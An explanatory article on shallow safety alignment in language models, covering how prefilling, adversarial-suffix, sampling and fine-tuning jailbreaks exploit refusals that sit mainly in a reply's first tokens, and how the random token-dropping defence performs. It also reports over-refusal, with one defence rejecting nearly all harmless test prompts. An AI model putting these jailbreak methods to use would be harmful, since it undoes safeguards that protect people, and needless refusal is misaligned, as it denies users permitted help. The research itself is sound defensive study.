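# Shallow safety alignment: why token-dropping and layer-editing jailbreak defences leave deeper attacks untouched

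## Refusal training, jailbreaks and the places where a model can be attacked

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a house. A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which are similar but involve an outsider trying to turn the system against its user.

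Researchers have proposed many defences against jailbreaks. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023) introduced random token dropping (RA-LLM) in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*. A program makes several copies of a request, deletes random parts of each, and rejects the request if the model refuses too many of the copies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced layer-specific editing (LED), which changes the weights of a few chosen layers, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*. Critics argue that both defences stop the known attacks but leave the underlying weakness in place.

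That weakness is often called shallow safety alignment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few words of its reply. Other researchers use "shallow" for quite different properties, and the case against the two defences depends on which property the word refers to.

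### From request to reply

When a user plainly asks a model for instructions on making a bomb, software first splits the request into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), has 32.

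Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each position separately. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. This is written softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A layer has many heads, each with its own learned way of computing queries, keys and values. The vector that a layer passes on for a token is that token's hidden state.

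At the top of the stack, a final linear step turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. A 300-token reply requires 300 passes, each of which includes the reply so far in its input.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how refusal arises along this path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced the model's MLPs with more interpretable units, called features, and traced which features activated which others. With the bomb request, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Those combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. These request features, together with features that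 mark a human-assistant dialogue, activated a cluster for harmful requests and refusals. That cluster raised the probability of "I", the word that very often begins Claude's refusals.

The trace is partial because the method takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain how the heads computed them. Lindsey and colleagues also got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But even this partial trace has several steps between the request and the first word of the refusal, and someone with access to the model's internals could interfere with any of them.

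### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, does not by itself produce reliable refusals. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers in 68.6% of cases and the pretrained Gemma-7B in 85.4%. The safety-trained versions did so in 0% and 2.1% of cases.

Developers usually make this change in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with example answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The training minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token at position t, y₍<t₎ are the tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns to yₜ. If some of the prompts are harmful and their example answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing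 on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

In preference training, a model learns from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions become the reward for further training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *RISA* (2026) describes it, learns directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For safety, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is the model's ordinary reply. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model had been induced to write, and chose the model's. Neither stage normally includes replies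 that start out harmful and then turn back, and Qi and colleagues connect this gap with shallow alignment.

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining leaves the model with separate features for many kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects these to general features for harmful requests, which then trigger the refusal. They found very few refusal features when they fitted their replacement units on pretraining data alone, which supports this hypothesis.

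Some developers have since stopped training models simply to refuse or comply. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used in GPT-5, that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give. Most of the research on shallow alignment used small downloadable models with the older kind of training, so its percentages may not apply to current commercial systems.

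### What an attacker can touch

Attacks differ in the access they need.

| Access level | What the attacker can change | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The request | Every user |
| Reply opening and sampling | The first tokens of the reply, or the settings for picking tokens | Users of some programming interfaces, and anyone who downloads the model |
| Internal activations | Hidden states and the outputs of attention heads, while the model runs | Anyone who downloads the model |
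| Weights | The model's parameters, for instance through further training | Anyone who downloads the model |

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and its users can usually only send and receive text. Where they have had more access, it was mostly control over how the reply begins. Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of a reply so that the model must continue from them. It has ordinary uses, such as forcing an answer into a given format, but in 2024 Qi and colleagues warned that attackers could exploit Anthropic's prefilling interface. Anthropic has since closed it on Claude 4.6 and later models, where a request that prefills the final reply returns an error, according to its *Prompting best practices*. Earlier models still accept such requests.

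Nasr and colleagues instead classify attackers by what they can observe. Some see the model's full internals, including gradients (which show how a small change in any number would alter the output). Some see the model's text and its scores for possible next tokens, and some see only the text. The two schemes are easy to confuse because an attacker can use the gradients of a downloaded model to search for a string of characters that defeats its refusals, then paste that string into an ordinary request. Designing this attack requires full access, but it enters as text, and Cao and colleagues note that such strings often work on other models too. In what follows, "prompt-level" describes where an attack enters, regardless of the access needed to prepare it.

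### Counting successful attacks

Jailbreak papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a reply that counts as a success, but their criteria for success vary widely.

The test that requires the least computation looks for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30. After setting aside error messages and provider-level blocks, it counts any reply of at least ten characters that contains none of these phrases as a jailbreak. This kind of test misclassifies replies that apologise and then comply as refusals, and refusals in unusual words as successful attacks. The main alternative is to have another model judge the reply.

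Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of scoring method matters. They ran eight attacks on three downloadable models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results by checking for refusal phrases, with a fine-tuned classifier and with a judge model. The judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and convincingness (c) and combined the ratings as (s + c − 2)/8. Refusals scored zero, and an attack succeeded if its reply scored above 0.5. A reply rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as a failed attack.

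Averaged over all attacks and models, the ASR was 68.3% by refusal phrases, 20.0% by the classifier and 26.8% by the judge. The widest gap came from an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, which succeeded in 144 of 150 cases by refusal phrases but only 4 by the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer. An attack built on fictional scenarios scored zero with the classifier but 56 of 150 with the judge, so the judge isn't just the stricter test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent labels for each reply, disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which one is mistaken.

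ASR also depends on the number of attempts, because a request usually counts as broken if any one of several tries succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, with the original wording and no attack, at the default randomness setting of a common program for running models. Every request produced at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half produced at least one that the judge counted as harmful. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

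The studies that matter most for the two defences measure attack success differently. Cao and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model gives a meaningful response without typical refusal text. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Charge*, used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences, found no unified evaluation procedure among them and warn that their own figures are not necessarily comparable from one defence to the next. Comparing ASRs with and without a defence is reasonably informative when both come from the same paper and the same judge, but there is very little to learn from comparing figures across papers.

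### Three meanings of "shallow"

Qi and colleagues use "depth" to mean output depth, which is how many tokens into the reply the effect of safety training reaches. A model is shallow in this sense if it refuses a request when it generates its own opening, but continues with a harmful answer when someone supplies an agreeable opening for it. Recent work such as *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses the term in the same way.

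Network depth refers to where in the stack of layers something happens. Zhao and colleagues removed a few early layers from several models and found that the models then answered harmful requests they had previously refused, which suggests that refusal depends on computation in the early layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* points instead to MLP layers and blocks in the middle of the network. A related question is how concentrated refusal is. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that safety relies on a small subset of heads, which could in principle be at any depth. Its title is nearly identical to that of Qi and colleagues' paper, with heads in place of tokens, so the two could be mistaken for reports of the same finding. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) is about refusal circuits, the sets of heads and MLPs that together carry out a refusal.

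People call some defences shallow because they act only on the prompt. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) describes prompt-level defences as working outside the model, where they detect, transform or add to the prompt before the model processes it. Random token dropping, for example, changes the copies of the request that go into the model but doesn't change the model's weights.

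These properties can vary independently, because every token of a reply passes through every layer. A refusal that depends on layer 30 may affect only the first word, and one that depends on layer 5 could affect the whole reply. Evidence that safety training fades after a few tokens therefore doesn't show which layers produce refusal, and evidence that some early layers are critical to safety doesn't show whether the model can recover from a harmful opening. We also can't infer anything about the model from the fact that a defence is placed at its input. Authors often conflate the three properties and cite evidence for one in support of another.

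### The claim about deeper attacks

Wu and colleagues claim that random token dropping stops prompt-level attacks and layer-specific editing stops embedding-level attacks, but that attacks entering deeper in the network get past both defences. They attribute the failure of earlier attacks to those attacks' focus on shallow layers.

Strictly, an embedding is the vector that enters the first layer, but Wu and colleagues also use "embedding-level" for methods that add a vector to hidden states at intermediate layers. By the "deeper level" they mean individual attention heads, which every layer has, so "deeper" refers at least as much to a finer component of the model as to a higher layer.

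The claim also needs three separate pieces of evidence. Token dropping has to be tested against attacks on the text, including attacks by people who know about the defence, and layer editing against attacks on hidden states. Showing that deeper attacks get past both defences requires running such an attack against a model with each defence in place.

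## Safety training that governs only the first words of a reply

The argument that safety training is shallow in output depth begins with how similar refusals are. Qi and colleagues, who introduced the idea in June 2024, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, their benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". For a safety-trained version of Gemma-7B, 96.7% of replies began with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues argue that these openings account for much of the models' safety and are not just a habit of style.

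To see how that could be, take a harmful request x and a harmful reply h, and split the reply into its first token h₁ and the rest, h₍>1₎. The probability that the model π produces the whole reply is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁).

Training can bring this product to zero by making the first token, h₁, impossible, even if the second factor stays at 1. In ordinary use, such a model never gives the harmful reply. But anyone who can get h₁ into the reply by other means also gets the rest of the harmful reply. Qi and colleagues present this as an extreme case and test how close real models come to it.

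### Comparing a model with its untrained base

Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with the pretrained model it came from, one token position at a time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the next token v are:

D(t) = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<t₎) · log[ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<t₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<t₎) ].

The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows when the trained model assigns high probability to tokens that had low probability under the base model. Suppose the trained model gives the token "I" a probability of 96%, the base model gives it 10%, and the other tokens keep the same relative proportions. The divergence is then about 2.0, using natural logarithms. If the two probabilities are instead 52% and 50%, it is less than 0.001.

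The divergence at each position depends on the text y that precedes it. For y, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that they had generated for the HEx-PHI requests with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The divergence at position 20 thus measures how differently the two models would continue a reply that begins with 19 tokens of a harmful answer. If it is near zero, safety training has made almost no difference to how the model continues after a harmful opening.

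For both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues cite similar work outside safety. Lin and colleagues found that the differences between chat models and their base models fade as the text gets longer. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" of Zhou and colleagues holds that alignment mostly changes the format a model uses with its users. Qi and colleagues added the connection to safety and to a set of attacks that people had until then studied separately.

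### Two experiments with fixed openings

If the first words of a reply matter so much, starting with a refusal should make even a model without safety training safer. When Qi and colleagues made the pretrained Llama-2-7B begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. With "I apologize" alone, it fell to 14.4%. Across five such openings, the rate ranged from 2.1% to 16.4%. For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the same openings reduced the rate from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

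The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a sentence beginning with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions. So a developer could get most of the measured safety by teaching a model a single phrase. The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but not that the developers' training produced models that use it. Qi and colleagues infer from the KL measurements that the models are "likely" exploiting it.

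The reverse experiment made the safety-trained model begin its reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. With 5 tokens fixed, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none when no tokens were fixed. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so the first 5 tokens, a few words at most, accounted for most of the increase.

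Some of the other 43% of replies may have been partly harmful rather than recoveries, because GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and Qi and colleagues counted only the 5s. The base model is also a better comparison than 100%, and it reached only 68.6% without a fixed opening. By that standard, a few dozen harmful tokens undo a large part of the effect of safety training.

### One weakness behind several attacks

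Most users of hosted models can't prefill a reply, but Qi and colleagues argue that several other attacks have the same effect indirectly.

One route is the adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that the attacker adds to the end of a request. The search usually looks for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely, not a complete harmful answer. Researchers have found this target easy to optimise, and it is enough because the model then supplies the rest of the harmful answer. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, one well-known attack of this kind succeeded on 36.5% of the HEx-PHI requests and 65.6% of another set.

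In a sampling attack, the attacker collects many replies to an unaltered request while varying the settings that control how tokens are picked. If a short refusal phrase is the only obstacle, a reply that happens not to begin with it is likely to continue into a harmful answer. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests and 84.3% of those in a second benchmark.

Fine-tuning attacks change the model's weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the effect at each token position. The aligned model assigned very low probabilities to the first few tokens of the harmful answers, so the loss and its gradient were much larger there than later in the answers. The model's probabilities also changed most at those positions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four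 and 87.9% after six. On the shallow account, so few steps suffice because the attacker only has to change the opening of the reply, since safety training had left most of the model's behaviour after that unchanged.

The explanation fits these attacks well, but that doesn't prove they share a cause. Changing the depth of the training gives better evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained the model to return to a refusal after a harmful start, prefilling, suffix and sampling attacks all succeeded less often. The improvement was smallest for suffixes, which suggests that they do something besides producing an agreeable opening. The explanation is also less useful for attacks that disguise a request so that the model doesn't recognise it as harmful. The model does begin its reply to these with an agreeable phrase, but it has already failed by misjudging the request.

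### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of training replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own replies. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

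Training can reach this state quickly. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, through reinforcement learning for safety. Over the first 40 steps, the reward rose fast and the model's refusals came to depend on the chat template, the formatting that software puts around a user's message. Between steps 40 and 100, the reward was close to its maximum, but the model refused more and more harmless requests. After that, the reward levelled off near 1.0 and the training signal shrank sharply. *DeShortcut-Align* studies shortcuts in the input, such as formatting and sensitive keywords, rather than output depth, but learning stops for a similar reason in both cases, because a model that already gets nearly full reward has little left to learn from. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes prompts that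 a model already handles well from reinforcement learning because the gradient vanishes on them.

Preference-training data may add to the imbalance. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred answers is often in their early tokens. They studied human preferences in general, so the finding may not apply to refusals. If it does, a model could satisfy most of the comparisons by changing only the start of its replies.

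#### Where harm is decided

Young (2026) states the point about reward as a theorem in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the harm-reducing training signal at position t is the covariance, over the possible tokens at that position, between hₜ and the gradient of the token's log-probability. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training gets no signal at that position.

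Suppose a model opens half of its replies with a refusal and half with agreement, and the replies that open with a refusal are always harmless while the others are always harmful. If harm is scored as 0 or 1, the expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. Because the first token fully determines the harm, later tokens receive no training signal. Young calls the last position that still affects the outcome the "harm horizon". On this view, a shallow model is optimal for the objective developers set, so better optimisation or more data of the same kind wouldn't make it deeper.

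Young reports no experiments, and the exact result assumes that a reply's harm is fully settled at the horizon. The prefilling results suggest that real openings don't fully settle it, since many replies scored below the maximum for harm even after 40 harmful tokens. For such cases Young proves a weaker result, that the signal at a position is at most a constant times the square root of the variance in harm that the position accounts for.

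Young also warns that a high KL divergence late in a reply is not enough to show that the model can recover there. All positions share the same weights, so training that changes the opening also shifts the probabilities later in the reply, and Young shows that beyond the harm horizon this shift is unrelated to harm. Testing for recovery also requires measuring how likely the model is to return to a refusal, which Young recommends doing at several positions.

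#### Weaker gradients at later positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, propose that shallow alignment results from how language models learn from sequences. Early tokens have short chains of dependency and feed into the prediction of every token that follows, so the weights that affect them receive contributions from many terms of the loss. A late token depends on a longer context and contributes only to its own term. On this account, the training signal weakens along the reply in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, which leaves safety training incomplete at later positions.

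Their measurements confirm the shallow pattern on a more recent model than the ones Qi and colleagues studied. On harmful requests, the divergence between the aligned Llama 3.1 8B and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on. But this describes the finished model, and most of the other explanations predict the same curve.

Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored tokens", tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 from position 15 on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. This is weak evidence for their account, because they attribute the high early counts to contention between the two models and the lower late counts to incomplete learning, and it is hard to say what count would have contradicted it. The comparison also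 paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the version change.

A further experiment is more convincing. When Bach and colleagues penalised tokens favoured by the base model during generation, the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The remaining differences between the two models evidently matter for safety. But four tokens into a reply, the model is still near the part that training changed most, so the result is weaker evidence about much later positions.

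#### A theorem about predictable text

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, from June 2026, starts from the tendency of language models to continue in whatever direction the text has taken. It calls a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of replies if, from some position t꜀ onwards, the model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, for arbitrarily small ε. The paper's theorem assumes that the base model is consistent in this sense on the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data.

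When one token already has almost all the probability, small changes to the weights hardly move any of the probabilities at that position. The paper proves that their gradient there is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights affect the model's raw token scores. The late part of a refusal therefore adds very little to a training step. Since the step leaves the late probabilities almost unchanged, the base model's consistency is only slightly weaker afterwards, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. After a fixed number of steps, the probabilities beyond t꜀ are still close to those of the base model.

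Besides consistency, the proof requires that the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, that the gradient of the loss stay bounded, and that the learning rate shrink as the number of steps grows. It covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but not reinforcement learning. It assumes that training succeeds on the opening words of a reply, and explains only why the change doesn't spread beyond them.

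The consistency assumption is the hardest to accept. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the actual next token a probability that rose steeply over the first positions and then stayed at around 0.5. The paper calls this a "soft" analogue of the assumption and reasonably points out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible. But the theorem's bound is much weaker at that level. The factor √(2ε) is about 0.14 when ε = 0.01, which is a strong suppression, but it rises to 1 when ε = 0.5, and the bound then no longer shows any suppression. The theorem describes an idealised model, and the measurements show that real models tend in the same direction.

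The same reasoning predicts that a model should be vulnerable in the middle of a refusal as well as at its start. The paper tested this with an attack that inserts a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, which requires control over the text of the reply. The attack succeeded in more than 75% of cases on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. A refusal that is already under way gives little protection, which casts doubt on the idea that safety training only needs to reach a few more tokens into the reply. Further fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain refusals didn't help either, and prefilling attacks still succeeded in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the length of the prefilled text.

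#### How far the explanations agree

Qi and colleagues and Young say that the later part of a refusal teaches the model little because the opening has already settled what comes next, and the consistency theorem implies the same. Bach and colleagues instead attribute the weak signal at later positions to the structure of the training, which would have this effect whatever the replies contained.

The difference matters for repairs. If later tokens carry little signal because they are predictable, training on replies that turn from harmful to safe should restore it, because a base model would not expect the turn. If the signal fades with position alone, such training should help much less. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on such replies, the KL divergence at later positions rose much higher, which favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out some fading with position as well.

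The evidence for all these explanations is narrow. Qi and colleagues measured Llama 2 and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters, and Bach and colleagues worked with the Llama and Qwen families. The consistency measurements come from two Llama models, and Young's account is purely mathematical.

### Newer training and models that reason first

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that how shallow safety alignment is depends on the training method. The paper measured how strongly DPO suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe replies at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, ordinary DPO had a mean effect of 3.3 on the paper's scale, averaged over three models, while a version that trains in stages reached 9.0. Ordinary DPO therefore still suppresses unsafe tokens well past the opening, but much less than the staged version does.

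*ShallowDefend* compared aligned and unaligned versions of a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked around the token that announces the decision, and then gradually vanished. This is roughly what Young would predict, since the model now decides about harm later in the text. The effect of safety training has therefore moved, but it does not extend to the end of the reply.

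*ShallowDefend* also shows that the result depends heavily on the comparison model. Both versions differed sharply from the original base model throughout the reply, because both had learned to write an assessment first, while the base model starts answering at once. Someone who looked only at that comparison might conclude that even the unaligned version had deep safety training.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether thinking at length before replying helps reasoning models notice a harmful request and change course. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state of the first thinking token whether the final reply would be a refusal. Given one reply that refused and one that complied, the classifier ranked the two correctly 84% to 95% of the time,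 depending on the model. Knowing only which word that token was barely helped the prediction. The signal was weak for most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the input, so the model was already leaning towards refusing or complying before it had written anything.

The thinking that followed rarely changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues cut off each line of thinking after 20% of its length and generated eight final replies from that point. The replies nearly always agreed, with disagreement below 0.2 on a scale where coin flips would average 0.875. Turning thinking off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where thinking did change the outcome, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

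In 15% to 34% of cases, the model's written thinking swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, as if the model were weighing the request. Between 71% and 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the final reply.

These results resemble the shallow pattern, but Ri and colleagues measured when a model's decision becomes predictable, whereas KL divergence measures where training changed the model. As they acknowledge, an early decision isn't a fault in itself, because some requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. The openings they held fixed were the model's own thinking, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that sticks to its own early decision would recover from a harmful opening supplied by someone else.

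An earlier study, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), found that reasoning models can also lose a refusal late. It used a similar classifier to track a model's intention to refuse as it reasoned. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, that intention stayed strong until the last few tokens before the reply and then dropped sharply. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models simply carry out their first inclination. The two studies may have measured different things, since a model can detect that a request is harmful and still be heading towards answering it. If so, safety in these models can fail at the start of the visible reply even when the thinking before it was sound.

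Almost no comparable evidence exists for the largest commercial models. Ri and colleagues tested only open-weight models of moderate size, which they list as a limitation. Measuring per-token divergence requires the next-token probabilities of both the trained model and its base, and companies that sell access to hosted models rarely provide either in full. Outsiders mostly have to infer the depth of these models' safety training from which attacks work.

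## Random token dropping: how it works and what its guarantee covers

Cao and colleagues' defence, RA-LLM, deletes random parts from anywhere in the input. They observed that a safety-trained model refuses most plainly worded harmful requests, and that the text attackers add to get round this often stops working once a few words are missing. Random deletion should therefore break many attacks while leaving enough of the harmful request for the model to recognise. RA-LLM works with an existing model and needs no retraining or separate classifier for harmful text.

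### The vote over damaged copies

A program first gives the model the unchanged request and rejects the request if the reply opens with a refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". Otherwise, it makes n copies of the request, deletes a random share p of the tokens from each, and has the model write up to ten tokens in answer to each copy. If the share of these short replies that contain a refusal phrase is above a threshold t, the program rejects the request. If not, the user receives the model's original reply. The default settings are n = 20, p = 0.3 and t = 0.2.

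At these settings, the program rejects a request when the model refuses at least 5 of the 20 copies. (An appendix on running time puts the number at 4, which doesn't match the printed algorithm.) If the model refuses each copy with probability q, the chance of rejection is

P(reject) = Σ C(20, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 5 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 20.

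| Chance that the model refuses a copy (q) | Chance of rejection, 5 refusals needed | Chance of rejection, 4 refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 13% |
| 20% | 37% | 59% |
| 30% | 76% | 89% |
| 40% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |

The vote turns a moderate tendency to refuse into near certainty. This helps against an attack because the deletions only have to break the attack in some of the copies. But if the model refuses 40% of the damaged copies of a harmless question, the program rejects that question 95% of the time.

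Cao and colleagues don't have the program reject a request after a single refusal, because deleting words can make a harmless request unintelligible. For example, "Do you like apples?" can become "Do you apples?". A model may respond to the garbled question with an apology, which the program would count as a refusal. The researchers also found that deleting a larger share of the tokens stops more attacks but makes the program reject more harmless requests, and that 10 or 15 copies of a request work about as well as 20.

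### The original results

Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM mainly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, two small downloadable chat models. For most of the attacks, they used 150 harmful requests on which a suffix attack had already succeeded, which is partly why the success rates without the defence are close to 100%.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, without → with RA-LLM | Guanaco-7B, without → with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|
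| Suffixes found by search for each request (GCG) | 98.7% → 10.7% | 96.0% → 6.7% |
| Suffixes meant to work across requests and models | 83.3% → 11.3% | 78.7% → 8.7% |
| Popular handwritten jailbreaks | 98.7% → 12.0% | 94.7% → 9.3% |
| Prompts refined by another language model (TAP) | 98.0% → 16.0% | 98.0% → 12.7% |
| Readable prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 90.7% → 42.0% | 98.7% → 16.7% |

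On the commercial model GPT-3.5, RA-LLM cut the success rate of the handwritten jailbreaks from 82.0% to 8.0%. The exception was AutoDAN on Vicuna, where four in ten attacks still succeeded. Cao and colleagues report this figure in an appendix, while their abstract gives the remaining success rate as "around 10% or less".

A test on 150 questions that people had typed into the Bing search engine measured how the defence affected ordinary users. Vicuna answered 99.3% of them without the defence and 98.7% with it. For Guanaco, the share fell from 95.3% to 92.0%, and for GPT-3.5 it stayed at 99.3%. Raising the threshold t to 0.35 removed the small loss on Vicuna, but the suffix attack then succeeded 15.3% of the time.

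RA-LLM added 3.93 seconds to Vicuna's average of 20.97 seconds per request and 3.76 seconds to Guanaco's 30.36, less than 20% in both cases. But Cao and colleagues timed it on attacks, and the program stops early once it gets enough refusals. A harmless request produces few refusals, so the program runs nearly all of the copies. Running all 20 copies added 42% to 44% to the response time, which is probably closer to what most users would experience. Cao and colleagues estimate that RA-LLM adds 125% to 150% to the cost of a request for someone who pays by the token, because the provider charges for the input again with every copy.

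### Related defences and independent tests

Several other defences from autumn 2023 also alter the input. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried having another model paraphrase the request, and retokenisation, which splits the text into different tokens. They also tried a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It caught practically all of the machine-made suffixes but flagged almost one ordinary prompt in ten, and when Cao and colleagues tried it on the handwritten jailbreaks, every successful one got past. *SmoothLLM* (2023) changes random characters in each of several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the replies. Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, deletes stretches of the input and rejects the request if a safety filter flags any of the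 shortened versions. Later results for these methods vary a lot. Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, found that retokenisation lowered the success of suffix attacks on a Mistral model from 41% to 35%, but raised the success of plain harmful requests from 6% to 28%.

Two independent teams have since compared RA-LLM with some of these methods. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, ran 13 attacks on Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Both teams used 50 harmful requests, and both list the defence as "Robust Aligned". They measured needless refusals on the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution.

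| Defence | Average ASR, Vicuna (Zhang and colleagues) | Harmless prompts refused | Average ASR, Llama (Mia and colleagues) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 5.2% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| RA-LLM | 11.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 100% |
| SmoothLLM | 43.5% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 23.1% | 99.6% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 37.9% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 33.2% |

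The attack figures confirm what Cao and colleagues reported. The refusal figures are very different from theirs. Mia and colleagues also ran the XSTest prompts on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, and RA-LLM again rejected every harmless one. (Oddly, the overview of defences in the same paper gives RA-LLM's main limitation as a minor impact on harmless replies.)

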